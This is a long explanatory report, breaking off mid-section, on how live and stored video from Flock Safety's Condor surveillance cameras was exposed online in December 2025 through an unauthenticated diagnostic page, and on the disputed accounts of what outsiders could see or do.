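# How live feeds from Flock Safety's Condor cameras were exposed on the open internet

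## Flock, its Condor cameras and the December 2025 reports

Flock Safety is an Atlanta company that supplies and runs networked cameras for police, cities and businesses in the United States. On 22 December 2025, the news site 404 Media and the YouTuber Benn Jordan reported that anyone on the internet could watch at least 60 of its Condor video cameras live, without a password. Flock confirmed the next day that a troubleshooting web page had been open to the internet on "a very small number" of Condors, and said it had fixed the problem. Flock and its critics have since argued about what an outsider could do through that page and how serious the exposure was. The Condor is not the camera most people associate with Flock.

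### The company

Garrett Langley, an electrical engineer in metropolitan Atlanta, started Flock in 2017 after a string of break-ins. He and two former colleagues, Matt Feury and Paige Todd, built the first prototype at his kitchen table in three weeks, according to the Fortune profile *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026). Their earliest customers were homeowners' associations, which run many American housing developments. The associations still made up more than 40% of the business after four years, but police contracts later came to dominate.

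Flock sold them plate readers, cameras that photograph passing vehicles and record their license plates. It has since added video cameras, gunshot detectors, drones, mobile security trailers and search software, and the company confirmed to Gioino that more than half of its new revenue now comes from products other than plate readers. The Condor is one of these newer products. Flock's customer list has also grown. The site menu above Flock Safety's *Flock Security Testing 2026*, a page from September 2026, has entries for police, prisons, schools, parks, apartment blocks, places of worship, shops, hospitals, banks and hotels. So a Flock camera over a parking lot may belong to the city or to the shopping mall next to it.

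In August 2026 Gioino reported that Flock's network covered more than 5,000 communities in 49 states and that the company was valued at $8.3 billion. Annual recurring revenue had passed $500 million in the first half of the year. Some customers were leaving. Between August 2021 and May 2026, 82 contracts ended, 39 of them in the last five months. Langley replied that the customer base was growing at ten times the rate of the losses.

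Counts of Flock's cameras vary by source and by what they include. PetaPixel's *Big Brother Left the Door Open* (2025), published a week after the first reports, gave researchers' estimate of 80,000 or more, including customers' own cameras where they feed into Flock's system. By September 2026, DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) had found 123,638 Flock cameras in service in a researcher's dataset, close to the company's public figure. DeFlock The USA campaigns against the cameras, which makes the agreement more convincing. By early December 2026, Flock Safety had announced in *An Important Update on Our Team* that it was cutting its headcount by 28% and concentrating on drones, plate readers and community safety.

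Only Condor cameras were exposed, so the most relevant figure is the share of Condors affected. Flock's statement about the exposure gives neither the number affected nor the number in service. The 60 exposed cameras are fewer than one in a thousand of the estimated 80,000 Flock cameras, but that comparison is the most favorable to Flock because the total includes other models.

### How a Condor differs from a plate reader

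A plate reader takes still pictures. "It's a static picture of a car, and then we read the license plate," Langley told the television station ABC7, in remarks that Gioino reports. The software also logs the vehicle's make, model, color and other identifying details, so an officer who has no plate number can type in a description instead. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*, from June 2026, gives the example of a green sedan with an American flag bumper sticker. Flock Safety's *What Do Flock Cameras Actually Capture?* (2026) describes the company's cameras as focused "on vehicles, not people". That description is fair enough for plate readers, which the page is about, but it does not fit a Condor.

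The Condor records video around the clock of whatever is in front of it. Flock Safety (2023) introduced it in a press release of 17 May 2023 as a subscription service for live and recorded video, and a solar-powered version followed a year later. The company has since been phasing out the name. In a question-and-answer page for neighborhoods, it lists the product as "Video (Live & Recorded)", formerly Condor, and says it gives footage of both vehicles and people. As of 24 November 2026, Flock Safety's *Video Cameras* listed two kinds. The fixed models point one way and zoom digitally. The others are PTZ (pan, tilt and zoom) cameras, which turn from side to side, tip up and down and magnify, and which an operator can steer remotely. The cameras in the December reports were PTZ cameras.

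Flock Safety's *Solar-Powered Condor PTZ* (2025), a sales sheet that appeared in a city council's papers in September 2025, describes a camera with two lenses. One covers a field of 90 degrees and the other, zoomed in, covers 5 degrees. The operator sees both views at once, with a frame on the wide one marking where the narrow one is aimed. At a distance of 100 feet, these angles work out to a strip about 200 feet across for the wide lens and just under 9 feet for the narrow one, which is roughly a person and some pavement on either side.

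Flock sells a fecalled Guardian Mode, in which the camera works without an operator to find people and vehicles in its field of view, zoom in on them for identifying details and follow their movements. Flock says that "the system captures fixed points in time, not continuous tracking." 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes an exposed feed in which a Condor on a bike path near Atlanta zooms in on a man on rollerblades and follows him as he goes by, which most people would call tracking. The two accounts may be compatible if Flock means that the camera moves from one subject to the next and keeps no unbroken record of anyone.

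Some descriptions of the Condor go further than the evidence. 404 Media wrote that it is designed to track "people, not vehicles", but Flock's own material always names both, and Police Magazine's *Flock Safety Expands Product Suite with Solar-Powered, AI-Enhanced Video and LPR Solution* (2024) describes the solar model as reading license plates too. Unlike a plate reader, a Condor also covers people, and does so on video. The San Francisco news site SFist wrote that Condors can do facial recognition. Flock's product page lists alerts when a person appears and a search through recorded footage, but doesn't mention matching faces to names, which is much harder than detecting that someone is there. A viewer with a sharp enough picture can still try to identify someone without the camera's help.

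### How the video normally reaches the police

The solar Condor needs no cables. It draws power from a panel and connects over LTE, the kind of mobile data link phones use. Chris Castaldo, Flock's chief information security officer, writes in *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* (2026) that the company's devices connect over private cellular networks. A private cellular network uses the same kind of radio link as ordinary mobile service, but it carries only a company's own devices, and outsiders cannot reach them from the public internet.

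From there the video goes to Flock's cloud, meaning computers that Flock rents and manages, where software sorts the footage so that people can search it. A customer, such as a police officer, can log in to Flock's platform to watch live video or recordings and to turn and zoom the camera. On Flock's product page, a lieutenant in Citrus Heights, California, describes an operator zooming in on traffic stops and telling the officer at the roadside what he sees. All of this goes through the cloud, so the customer doesn't need to contact the camera directly.

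The second way in is through the diagnostic interface, a small web page on each Condor camera. Flock Safety's *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025) called the same page a debug interface, and 404 Media called it an administrator control panel. Castaldo explains that field technicians use it to set up and troubleshoot the cameras, and that Flock meant it for someone physically present at the device. Such a page is useful because a technician aiming a new camera wants to see the picture, and a camera that has lost its connection can't report the fault through the cloud.

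In December 2025 this page had no login. Outsiders could not reach it as long as the camera was on a private cellular network, but that network was the only protection. If a camera ended up on the public internet, anyone could open the page. The police login did not prevent this, because visitors could reach the page without it.

Customers would have had difficulty noticing the exposure. Flock sells the camera as a service that includes installation, maintenance and upgrades, and promises "no IT overhead" in its sales sheet. A police department that buys a camera on those terms presumably has no one checking which network it is on.

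### The people who reported it

Benn Jordan found the exposed cameras. He is a musician whose YouTube channel began with sound synthesis and expanded to science and technology, and he has no formal background in security research, according to Engadget. He lives near Atlanta, where Flock cameras are hard to avoid. In 404 Media's January 2026 interview, *How Benn Jordan Discovered Flock's Cameras Were Left Streaming to the Internet*, he describes coming across them on Shodan, a search engine for devices reachable from the internet, in the middle of the night while putting off sleep. Jordan says openly that he considers privacy a human right and Flock's network a violation of the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

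He passed what he had to Jon Gaines, a security researcher who works under the name GainSec, and Gaines found more. Gaines had recently reported many weaknesses in Flock's plate readers, and some of that work featured in a video that Jordan released in November 2025. Jordan says that Gaines lost his job within two days of the video, and he believes the two events are connected because of the timing and because Gaines seemed to be a valued member of his team. This evidence is suggestive but doesn't establish a connection.

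Jason Koebler, a cofounder of the journalist-owned 404 Media and former editor-in-chief of the technology site Motherboard, checked the exposed feeds in person. He drove about two hours from his home in Los Angeles to Bakersfield, California, where some of the cameras were, and watched himself live on his phone as he walked in front of two of them. Both he and Jordan had criticized Flock before, but the visit is stronger evidence than either man's opinion because Koebler could recognize himself on the feeds.

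### Timeline

- **November 2025.** Jordan releases his video on weaknesses in Flock's plate readers. On 6 November Flock Safety (2025) answers a researcher's white paper, published the day before, on the security of its devices. None of this concerns the exposed Condors.
- **22 December 2025.** 404 Media publishes Koebler's article. Jordan's own video on the Condors is out by the same day.
- **23 December 2025.** Flock posts its first public statement. The Verge picks up the story, and the Denver station 9NEWS follows on 24 December with a report on a camera in Douglas County, according to the dated list of coverage in OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025).
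- **January 2026.** The story spreads. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, passes it on to his readers on 2 January in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (2026), and SFist covers it on 6 January. Koebler's interview with Jordan comes out on 12 January.
- **February 2026.** Flock announces that it has hired the security firm Bishop Fox for its annual penetration test, an authorized attempt to break into its systems and report the weak points.
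- **27 March 2026.** Castaldo publishes Flock's fuller explanation, which traces the exposure to a change made by a cellular carrier.
- **22 September 2026.** Flock publishes a summary of what Bishop Fox found.

Several accounts put the start of these events in the wrong month. Jordan's Condor video must have appeared before January 2026, the date Castaldo gives. Flock complained of "recent third-party coverage" in a statement on 23 December, and Law Officer's *Flock Exposed* (2025), written for police readers and dated 22 December, describes Jordan's discovery under an image credited to his YouTube channel. The January interview probably caused some of the confusion. Slashdot's *What Happened After Security Researchers Found 60 Flock Cameras Livestreaming*, from 17 January, correctly places the Condor video about three weeks earlier, but presents Jordan's November video on the plate readers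 as that week's release. The page for Flock's first statement may also mislead readers, because it now shows 24 July 2026 at the top and the true publication date in smaller print below.

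## What the exposed cameras showed and how reporters checked it

Jordan first opened a diagnostic interface, before he had seen any live picture. He told 404 Media in an interview that he had previously noticed the same models on Shodan, the device search engine, but had passed over them. The interface required no username or password, and it gave him access to the live feed and about a month of stored video. He, Gaines and Koebler then began working out where the cameras were and what they were filming.

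### What was on the feeds

The cameras mostly showed people going about their day. Jordan thought he had probably seen more footage without cars than with them. 404 Media reported that one Condor followed a man through a Macy's parking lot in Bakersfield and another filmed drivers waiting at a stoplight in high resolution. In a recording he made during his Bakersfield trip, Koebler also mentions a skate park, a soccer field and what looked like a Christmas fair. He and Jordan found cameras in California, Georgia, New York and Louisiana.

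*Dozens of Flock AI camera feeds were just out there*, Roth's article in The Verge, quotes several scenes from Jordan's video. Jordan watched a man leave his house in New York in the morning, a woman jog alone on a forest trail in Georgia, and a couple argue at a street market in Atlanta.

The playground footage troubled Jordan most. Children were playing with no adult in view, and he says it was the first time in his work on Flock that he felt immediately scared. Koebler also watched a playground feed and was relieved that few people came. Jordan describes a man of about 30 who walked out to the swings, looked around to check that he was alone, swung happily for fifteen minutes and left. The man did nothing private in the usual sense, but Jordan doubts he would have enjoyed himself if he had known someone was watching.

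These scenes were picked from many hours of footage because they were striking. They also come from fewer places than it may seem. Jordan, quoted in Roth's article, places the lone jogger on the same trail as the man on rollerblades, whom Koebler and Jordan both describe in some detail.

### The man on rollerblades

The trail is the Peachtree Creek Greenway, a paved path in Brookhaven, a suburb of Atlanta. A few minutes after the first Condor followed the man as he passed, he appeared on a second exposed camera farther along. At some point he stopped beneath one of the cameras and took out his phone, and the people watching could see rollerblading videos on its screen.

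That last detail is plausible because the camera's view can be very narrow. If the camera was the two-lens model in Flock's sales sheet, its zoomed-in lens covers 5 degrees, which at 30 feet is a strip about 2 feet 7 inches wide. A phone held upright would fill roughly a tenth of that width, or about 180 pixels in an ordinary high-definition picture. That is enough to tell what kind of video is playing, though probably not to read a text message. The 30-foot distance and the high-definition resolution are assumptions.

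Koebler and Jordan had both feeds and recognized the man on the second camera. Neither describes Flock's system tracking him from one camera to the next. A stranger with the same two links could have followed him just as easily, and would have learned which way he was heading and roughly how fast.

People who use the path found out from Jordan's video, "This Flock camera leak is like Netflix for stalkers," which had more than 1.2 million views by April 2026. The local news outlet ACPC interviewed Jason Hunyar, a software salesman from nearby Dunwoody who walks on the path with his wife, for *'Communities are watching'* (2026). He said seeing the Greenway in the video was "an unsettling feeling."

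### How many cameras, how much video, for how long

Published counts run from about 40 to at least 70.

| Who gave the figure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan, interviewed by 404 Media | about 40 | Cameras he found himself, at least 10 of them active |
| Koebler, in his field recording | between 40 and 60 | Live cameras found so far |
| 404 Media, in its article | at least 60 | Condors |
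| Roth | more than 60 | Cameras with open livestreams |
| Law Officer | nearly 70 | Exposed devices, "many" of them Condors |
| Engadget | at least 70 | Flock cameras, "many" of them Condors |
| Flock Safety | "a very small number" | Condors |

The counts probably differ partly because they were made at different times. Jordan's figure covers what he found before Gaines joined in with better searches. Koebler made his recording before his article came out, by which time the count had reached 60. Law Officer, in an article summarizing Jordan's video, reports that the number grew quickly.

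The two highest figures are hard to reconcile with Flock's statement. If only "many" of about 70 devices were Condors, the rest were something else, but Flock ruled out plate readers, audio devices and trailers. The searches may have turned up a few devices that nobody could identify, or two writers may have been imprecise. The figure of at least 60 is the safest to use, because 404 Media uses it specifically for Condors and its reporter had worked with the people doing the searching.

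That figure is a minimum. Jordan says he "didn't really do a count" and, after reaching ten, stopped checking which cameras were active. A device search engine lists what its scanners have reached, so it can miss a camera or keep listing one that has gone offline. Jordan also got an email from someone who had independently found a similar camera, but he doesn't say whether he already knew about that one. Koebler said in his recording that he didn't know whether he had the total. Flock was in a much better position to know, but PetaPixel noted that it did not give a number.

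The sources nearly agree on how much stored video there was. 404 Media reports 30 days, while Jordan and Law Officer report 31. PetaPixel gives 30 days in one paragraph and "months" in another, but "months" is almost certainly a mistake. Koebler, however, said in his field recording that he believed the page saved about eighteen minutes at a time. He may have been describing the length of a single clip, since his later article gives 30 days.

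A month of continuous recording is 720 hours per camera. If all 60 cameras held a full month, which nobody has shown, the open archive contained about 43,000 hours of footage, or nearly five years.

How long the pages stayed open is the least certain of the three. Koebler's estimate in the January interview was "at least days, maybe weeks." The lower end is well supported, because Jordan found the cameras, told Koebler about them, and both men later traveled to stand in front of some. There is little evidence for the upper end. Flock's security chief, Castaldo, says the exposure lasted "a short amount of time" and dates the change that caused it only to "2025". Nieland (2025), in *Vendor error ‘exposed’ some Cedar Rapids police cameras*, reported that the duration was also unclear in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, where the police confirmed that at least one of the city's cameras was affected. Jordan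 remembers seeing the same models in earlier listings, which might point to a longer exposure, but he hadn't opened those listings, so he can't say whether they were the same cameras or whether they were open.

The archive makes the length of the exposure less important, because a visitor to a camera that was open for a single afternoon could still have watched footage from the previous month.

### Standing in front of the cameras

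Koebler's trip to Bakersfield was a simple experiment that addressed most of the doubts about the feeds. Until then, they could have been old recordings on a loop, a sales demonstration, or footage from another company's cameras.

He tested two cameras. One was mounted high above a traffic signal outside a business park. He walked into the intersection with the feed open on his phone, looked up at the camera and waved, and saw himself on the screen. Colleagues hundreds of miles away watched him on the same feed. The other camera was on a traffic light by a shopping mall, where he walked his dog past it and filmed the camera while it filmed him. He guessed that the mall owned that one because the mall had plate readers at every entrance, but he wasn't sure.

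Koebler's wave tested whether the feed was live. He chose when to wave, so a stored recording could not have contained it, and a picture that matched his movements as he made them had to be live or very nearly so. He could also see that the camera he was waving at was a Flock Condor.

Koebler's colleagues watched the feed from other cities, which they could only have done over the internet. If he alone had seen it, his phone might have been connecting directly to the camera from the sidewalk, since Flock meant the diagnostic interface for a technician standing at the camera. Some of the plate-reader weaknesses in Jordan's November video also required someone to press buttons on the device. 404 Media mentions remote viewers for the business park camera but not for the mall, so this part of the test covers only one camera.

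Jordan did his own test on the Greenway. He stood beneath a Condor with its feed open and recorded himself through the camera as he read out Flock's response to his earlier investigations. According to 404 Media, he filmed himself in front of several cameras on the path. The pictures were closer than Koebler's, which were very wide shots, and Jordan says he could hear the cameras move and see them turning to follow him. He also says people on the trail stopped to ask why he was talking to a security camera, and he showed them the live footage of themselves on his phone. They had no stake in the matter and could in principle be good witnesses, but Jordan doesn't name them and is the only source for the encounter.

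Better confirmation of the Brookhaven test comes from Castaldo, who criticizes Jordan's conduct. He complains that Jordan did not report the problem to Flock before going public, but he accepts that Jordan traveled to one of the cameras and filmed himself reading a statement.

Koebler also obtained Flock's contracts with cities for Condor cameras, studied company presentations about the technology, and matched what a handful of the feeds showed to real cities and towns. A contract can show that a city bought Condors, and a recognizable street can show where a camera is, so together they can link a feed to its likely owner without a visit. But they don't show that the feed is live. For most of the 60 cameras, the evidence is that they had the same kind of page and feed as the ones the two men visited.

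Jordan also showed the feeds to WPTV, a Florida television station, which reported on them in *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*. The Cedar Rapids police confirmed their camera two days after his video named the city. Flock itself agreed that the page had been reachable from the internet and that live or recorded video was visible on it. Nobody now disputes that the feeds were real and could be viewed without a login.

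Both men sensibly checked cameras within reach of home, but that sample is a poor basis for estimating how many were exposed. The visits also don't show when the pages first became accessible or who else was watching.

### Whether anyone else had been watching

Jordan thinks someone else had already tried to watch the feeds. On one of the first cameras he opened, before he had told Gaines, he found video player errors in the logs from 45 minutes earlier. He reasoned that the player would not start on its own, so another person must have tried to watch and had trouble. He didn't believe Flock's staff would sit watching a playground. He acknowledged to Koebler that "you can't really prove it".

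The same trace could have an innocent explanation. The page existed for Flock's technicians, one of whom may have been troubleshooting. An automated scanner may also have loaded it, since Castaldo points out that such services constantly scan the internet. Jordan's assumption about Flock's staff is also weaker than it sounded at the time. Hunyar later found through public records requests that company executives had been logged in to cameras at a Jewish community center in Dunwoody. Flock told ACPC that the city was a demonstration partner and had authorized selected employees to show Flock's products. Those were ordinary account logins unrelated to the diagnostic interface, but they show that Flock employees looked at customers' cameras for reasons other than repair.

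The email from the other finder is somewhat better evidence, because the sender says they found a camera. But it reached Jordan after he had told the others, and Jordan doesn't say when the sender first saw the camera or whether the sender watched anything.

The cameras were listed on a device search engine, a tool used by both security researchers and criminals, and this is a stronger reason than either clue to think other people found them. A musician found them while putting off sleep, so it would be surprising if nobody else had. Flock asserted in its December statement that no sensitive or confidential information "was accessed or accessible", but neither that statement nor Castaldo's article mentions a review of who had visited the pages. At least three people outside the company watched the feeds, and it seems likely, though unproven, that others did.

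### The view from a public roadway

Flock's main defense of what viewers saw, given in its December statement, is that the video was comparable to "what can be observed from a public roadway." Castaldo made a stronger claim in March, saying that a viewer would see no more than someone standing directly under the camera.

This is often true of a single live moment. Anyone at that intersection in Bakersfield could have watched Koebler wave and seen him more clearly than in the wide shot on his phone. The man leaving his house in New York was presumably visible to his neighbors. People in public accept that others may see them.

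Flock's defense fails for the stored video, which its statement also covers. Someone standing under a camera can't see what happened there the day before, let alone three weeks earlier. Gathering what one camera held would have meant standing in the same spot day and night for a month, and somebody would have noticed.

A month of footage also shows people's habits. Jordan told WPTV that this made the exposure different from access to an ordinary security camera, because a viewer could learn that a certain woman regularly walked a forest trail alone at seven in the evening. On The Jordan Harbinger Show, an interview podcast, he said that 30 days of video from a trail, a parking lot and a playground had let him build detailed profiles of strangers, including when they were home. A burglar or stalker would want that information. In the same interview, he compared Flock's plate readers to the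 phone tracking in *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 case in which the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's location history. The ruling restrains the government, not private individuals, but the Court's reasoning that a long record of someone's movements reveals far more than any one sighting also applies to a month of video of the same path.

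The zoom feature is harder to judge. A person beneath the camera on the Greenway might have glanced at the man's phone, but only by standing beside him, and he would have noticed. Jordan also said on the podcast that someone could zoom in on a front door while a person typed in the entry code. He gave no example of this happening, so his remark is best read as a concern about what the equipment could do. The risk also depends partly on whether outsiders could steer the cameras, which Flock denies.

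Jordan used the footage to identify some of the people, and Law Officer reports that, starting from one face, he found professional, medical and financial details within minutes. A viewer at home could pick from dozens of places across the country and rewind until someone's face was clear, without anyone on the street knowing. A passer-by with a good camera could in theory identify people too, but with more effort and risk. The man on the swings had looked around for people, but he could not have seen that a month-long archive of footage was open to strangers.

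Neither Jordan nor 404 Media reported that anyone had used the feeds to commit a crime. They describe a loss of privacy that did occur and a danger that might have followed from it. Flock would have had a stronger argument if it had said that nobody was known to have come to harm, rather than that the feeds showed nothing significant.

### What the AI did

Jordan said the phone was legible because "the camera's AI automatically zoomed in on it", as it had on the arguing couple. He and Koebler were inferring this, since police officers can also steer a Condor by hand and a feed doesn't show whether an officer or the software is aiming the camera. But the cameras picked up one passer-by after another, including dog walkers, which matches Flock's description of its automatic mode and which a busy officer would be unlikely to do by hand.

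The AI made the exposure worse because it found people and framed them more closely, whereas an ordinary fixed camera over the same path would mostly have recorded small figures in a wide view. A stranger who opened the page saw these closer views without having to control the camera. Flock designed the feature to give police usable evidence, but a close view of someone's face is just as usable to anyone else who obtains it.

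The exposure happened because a page with no login had ended up on the public internet, and a camera without AI would have leaked in the same way. According to Flock, the diagnostic interface gave no access to its search and analytics features, so visitors could not have used it to type in a description and pull up every matching person. Jordan seems to have found the routines and faces by looking through the recordings manually.

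Official-looking sources have blurred this distinction. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that lists the case as an AI incident, its term for an event in which an AI system has led to actual harm. According to the page, software wrote the summary and the reasoning. The main explanation is about an AI system that helped police locate a suspect, not the exposure. It matches the monitor's note on a Politico article about Flock's chief executive, which the software had grouped with coverage of the exposure. The note on The Verge's report is about the right event but describes the misconfiguration as a malfunction of the AI. The page also carries a disclaimer that its contents are not the official views of the OECD or its members, so the listing is a sign of how widely the story spread but is weak evidence of what went wrong.

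## Whether outsiders could control the cameras or delete footage

Many summaries of the exposure say that strangers could "control" the cameras, which could mean changing a setting on a web page or turning the lens toward someone's window. A visitor to the diagnostic interface might have had five distinct powers: watching live, downloading stored video, reading logs and running diagnostics, changing settings or deleting video, and moving the lens. Flock confirmed that visitors could watch live, but there is no first-hand evidence that they could move the lens.

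### Downloads, logs and diagnostics

Nobody disputes that outsiders could watch the live feeds, which Koebler and Jordan confirmed by standing in front of the cameras. The evidence that outsiders could download footage is almost as strong. 404 Media reported that anyone could download the 30-day archive. Jordan says in *This Week on What the Hack*, a 2026 podcast from the data-removal company DeleteMe, that he read Flock's statement beneath a camera, then went home and downloaded the footage of himself.

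Flock Safety did not mention downloads in its December statement. A download option would make little difference for a single clip, since anyone who can play a video can record the screen. It would matter more for a whole archive, because recording a month of video from a screen at normal speed takes a month.

Jordan read the logs, which record what a device's software has done, and found player errors that made him suspect an earlier visitor. Flock, however, said in its statement that live or recorded video was "the only content visible". Jordan's account is more believable on this point, because 404 Media had listed the logs a day before Flock's statement, and Jordan later described a particular error and when it occurred. A troubleshooting page would also normally include a record of faults. Flock may have meant only that no customer data was visible.

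The pages may have differed between cameras. In his field recording, which 404 Media included in its January interview, Koebler says a visitor could "sometimes" see logs and "sometimes" the type of camera. Jordan also mentions finding different setups. Visitors may therefore have been able to do things on some cameras that they couldn't do on others, which could explain some of the disagreement with Flock.

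404 Media also reported that visitors could run diagnostics. This is likely, since Flock describes the page as a troubleshooting tool, but neither Koebler nor Jordan describes running a test or says what it would have done. A test that only checked a camera's connection would be harmless, but one that restarted the camera would interrupt its recording.

### Changing settings

Koebler wrote in his article that anyone could change settings and see log files, but he said in the January interview that visitors could see the settings and change some of the logs, "which we did not do". He may have misspoken, and the written account is probably more careful. But if visitors could change the logs, an intruder could have removed the traces of a visit, making it harder for Flock to find out who had been there.

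Flock has never directly addressed whether visitors could change settings. Castaldo's explanation gives some support to 404 Media's report, because setting up a camera, one of the page's two purposes, normally involves changing something on it. Flock's December statement denies that the page allowed "camera control", but for a camera that turns and zooms, control usually means steering. If Flock meant only steering, its denial and 404 Media's report could both be true.

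It is also unclear which settings were available. They may have been limited to minor ones, such as the time zone, or included the ability to turn off recording, which could help a burglar.

### Deleting video

Jordan makes the most serious claim, that he could have deleted any of the footage "by simply pressing a button." He says this in his Condor video, which Slashdot quotes, and adds that he could see where the camera kept the files. He says he didn't modify the cameras because doing so would have been illegal. In the January interview, he repeated that he had been able to delete a month of recordings.

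Such recordings may be evidence in criminal cases. One Slashdot reader argued that a defense attorney could use the mere possibility of deletion to create reasonable doubt. The attorney would presumably have to show that the exposure affected a camera relevant to the case, and the reader named no case where this had happened.

Flock's December statement did not mention deletion, although Jordan's video was already out. In March, Castaldo denied that deletion was possible, writing that there is "no way to control the camera, or delete or modify recorded video." He is in a better position than Jordan to know, because he can ask the engineers who built the page. But he joined Flock only at the end of 2025, so he is probably relying on what colleagues told him about how the page worked during the exposure. He most likely means the page as Jordan found it, because the denial comes in the middle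 of his account of the exposure. But he uses the present tense, and the same post announces that the page now requires a login, so he could be describing the page after that change.

Jordan's evidence is that he saw a delete button. A button on a web page only sends a request, which the software on the camera may or may not carry out. Deletion might have required further permission. The function might have been unfinished or switched off, as sometimes happens in tools a company builds for its own staff. Or the button might have removed a clip from the list on the page but left the file in place. But Flock had let anyone who reached the page watch a month of video without a password, so it would not be surprising if deleting the video didn't need one either.

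Even a working delete button might not have destroyed the footage permanently. Flock says that the page gave no access to its cloud, so Jordan was presumably looking at files stored on the camera. Flock had said that its cloud held the vast majority of evidence, in a response to earlier research that Jordan read aloud on the Greenway and that DeleteMe's podcast replays. If that was also true of Condor video, the police might have lost only a local copy. But the research was about plate readers, and Flock said in the same response that data stays on a device for a very limited time. A Condor with a month of video on it evidently worked differently. Neither Flock nor Jordan has said whether the cloud held a copy of everything on the camera.

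*Trust Me, Bro*, by van Pelt, one of Flock's fiercest critics, answers Castaldo's post section by section. Van Pelt complains that the post offers almost no evidence, and it offers none for its denial of deletion. Yet he quotes passages on either side of that denial without challenging the denial itself. He was eager to catch Castaldo in a falsehood, so he would probably have used proof of deletion if he had known of any.

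### Why nobody pressed the button

The obvious test was to delete a clip and see whether it disappeared. In the United States, this could have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against computer intrusion. The Act counts any impairment to the integrity or availability of data as damage, and deleting a police recording without permission seems to fit. Castaldo cites the Act against Jordan's November video on plate readers, writing that the video's makers would have committed a federal crime if they had really hacked Flock. His remark, though not about the Condors, shows how Flock might have regarded an outsider who tested the delete button.

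Jordan told 404 Media that the law limited him to using the search engine and clicking on what he found. He believed a proper audit of the cameras' software would have turned up far more, but he couldn't have reported the results. His lawyers had stopped an earlier project, in which he wanted to track two Georgia politicians for a week through Flock's network, with their consent. He had discussed the idea with one of the politicians' teams. He said on DeleteMe's podcast that the lawyers told him he would go to jail because he would be accessing Flock's cloud. The politicians' consent to being tracked would not have given him permission to use Flock's computers.

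Only Flock could give that permission. Jordan says in the Condor video that he publicly offered to pay for research on its deployed devices and to let the company supervise, but got no response. Castaldo points out that Flock has long had a program for researchers to report weaknesses. If Jordan had reported the Condors before releasing his video, he could have asked Flock to check the button, but he would have depended on the company to publish an unwelcome answer.

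Customers may have a better chance of finding out. Castaldo invites those who want to do their own authorized security assessment to contact Flock, so a police department could ask to test a Condor, though it would need one running the software from before the December fix. Bishop Fox also tested the PTZ cameras in early 2026, with access to all of Flock's source code. Flock's public summary of that work does not cover what visitors could do through the exposed page, but customers can download the full report.

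### Moving the lens

404 Media does not list steering the camera among the things the page allowed. It says people can control Condors manually, but it attributes this to Flock's marketing material, which describes what paying customers can do through the company's platform.

Jordan describes the cameras as moving on their own. If he had found steering controls, he could have filmed a camera turning at his command during his visit to the Greenway, which would have made a striking scene in his video. He was willing to talk about a delete button he had never pressed, so he would surely have mentioned steering controls if he had seen them. Gaines, who has more technical expertise, told the podcast that the page was "a nice little web application" and didn't mention steering either.

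Flock has twice denied that outsiders could control the cameras, and nothing that Jordan, Gaines or Koebler reports having seen contradicts this. One reason for doubt is that a technician setting up a camera that turns and zooms might well want to steer it from the same page, so it would make sense for Flock to have put the controls there. Visitors might also have affected the camera's movement indirectly, for example by switching off its automatic following, if the page had such a setting. Both possibilities are guesses about how the page was designed.

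### How "change settings" became "control"

Part of the confusion probably comes from 404 Media's name for the page, "administrator control panel". On a computer, a control panel is a page of settings, but for a camera that turns, the term can suggest controls for steering it. A week later, PetaPixel wrote that visitors could in some cases "interact with administrative controls". Readers could easily have taken that to mean more than the functions it listed further down, which were close to 404 Media's list: settings, diagnostics, logs and downloads.

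The OECD monitor's software-written summary goes further, stating that the exposure allowed anyone to "control the cameras". Its note on The Verge's report, also written by software, states that "unauthorized viewing and control occurred". Roth's article in The Verge describes no such event, only things that visitors could have done.

Some Slashdot readers jumped to the same conclusion from the settings. One thought it would be easy to turn a camera toward a private area, and another worried that someone could point one at a wall or the sky. Others discussed planting or replacing evidence, though Jordan had claimed only that he could delete footage.

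The deletion claim changed less, but reports gradually stopped making clear that it came from Jordan. Roth combined 404 Media's list with Jordan's claim in one sentence and credited both, which made it hard to tell who had made the deletion claim. WPTV then reported without attribution that people could "even delete video from the system", directly after saying that the company had confirmed the breach. It also told viewers that outsiders could "manipulate" police feeds, without explaining what that meant.

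The company statements that WPTV quotes describe a configuration issue on a small number of cameras and confirm neither point. In an email to police departments, Chris Colwell, a senior vice president at Flock, called Jordan's claims inaccurate, though WPTV does not say which claims he meant. WPTV also does not report seeing Jordan delete or alter anything. By April 2026, Cybercrime Magazine (2026) was stating without attribution that the researchers had been able to view 30 days of recordings "with the option to delete the footage".

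By January, Jordan and Koebler were complaining that people retelling their work in short online videos were getting details wrong. Koebler said that some of these versions had spread much further than the original reporting, and Jordan was afraid that Flock would use such mistakes to threaten people with legal action. Exaggeration also lets Flock deny that strangers steered its cameras without saying whether strangers could change the settings.

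### Where the evidence stands

| Power | Who reported it from first-hand use | Did anyone do it? | Flock's position | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching live | Jordan, Koebler | Yes | Confirmed | Agreed |
| Downloading stored video | Jordan, Koebler | Yes, Jordan | Confirmed that recordings were visible; silent on downloads | Agreed in substance |
| Reading logs | Jordan, Koebler | Yes | Said that only video was visible | Disputed, with better evidence for Jordan and Koebler |
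| Running diagnostics | Koebler | Neither man describes doing so | Calls the page a diagnostic tool | Likely, but details unknown |
| Changing settings | Koebler | No | No direct answer | Unresolved |
| Deleting video | Jordan | No | Denied in March 2026 | Disputed and untested |
| Moving the lens | Nobody | No | Denied in December 2025 and March 2026 | No first-hand support |

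## How Flock explained the exposure and what it changed

Flock gave no cause in its first public statement about the exposed Condors. A Flock executive later told police departments that the cameras were part of a test, and three months after the first statement, Flock's security chief, Chris Castaldo, blamed a cellular carrier. Both explanations could be true, but they assign responsibility differently.

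### The first statements

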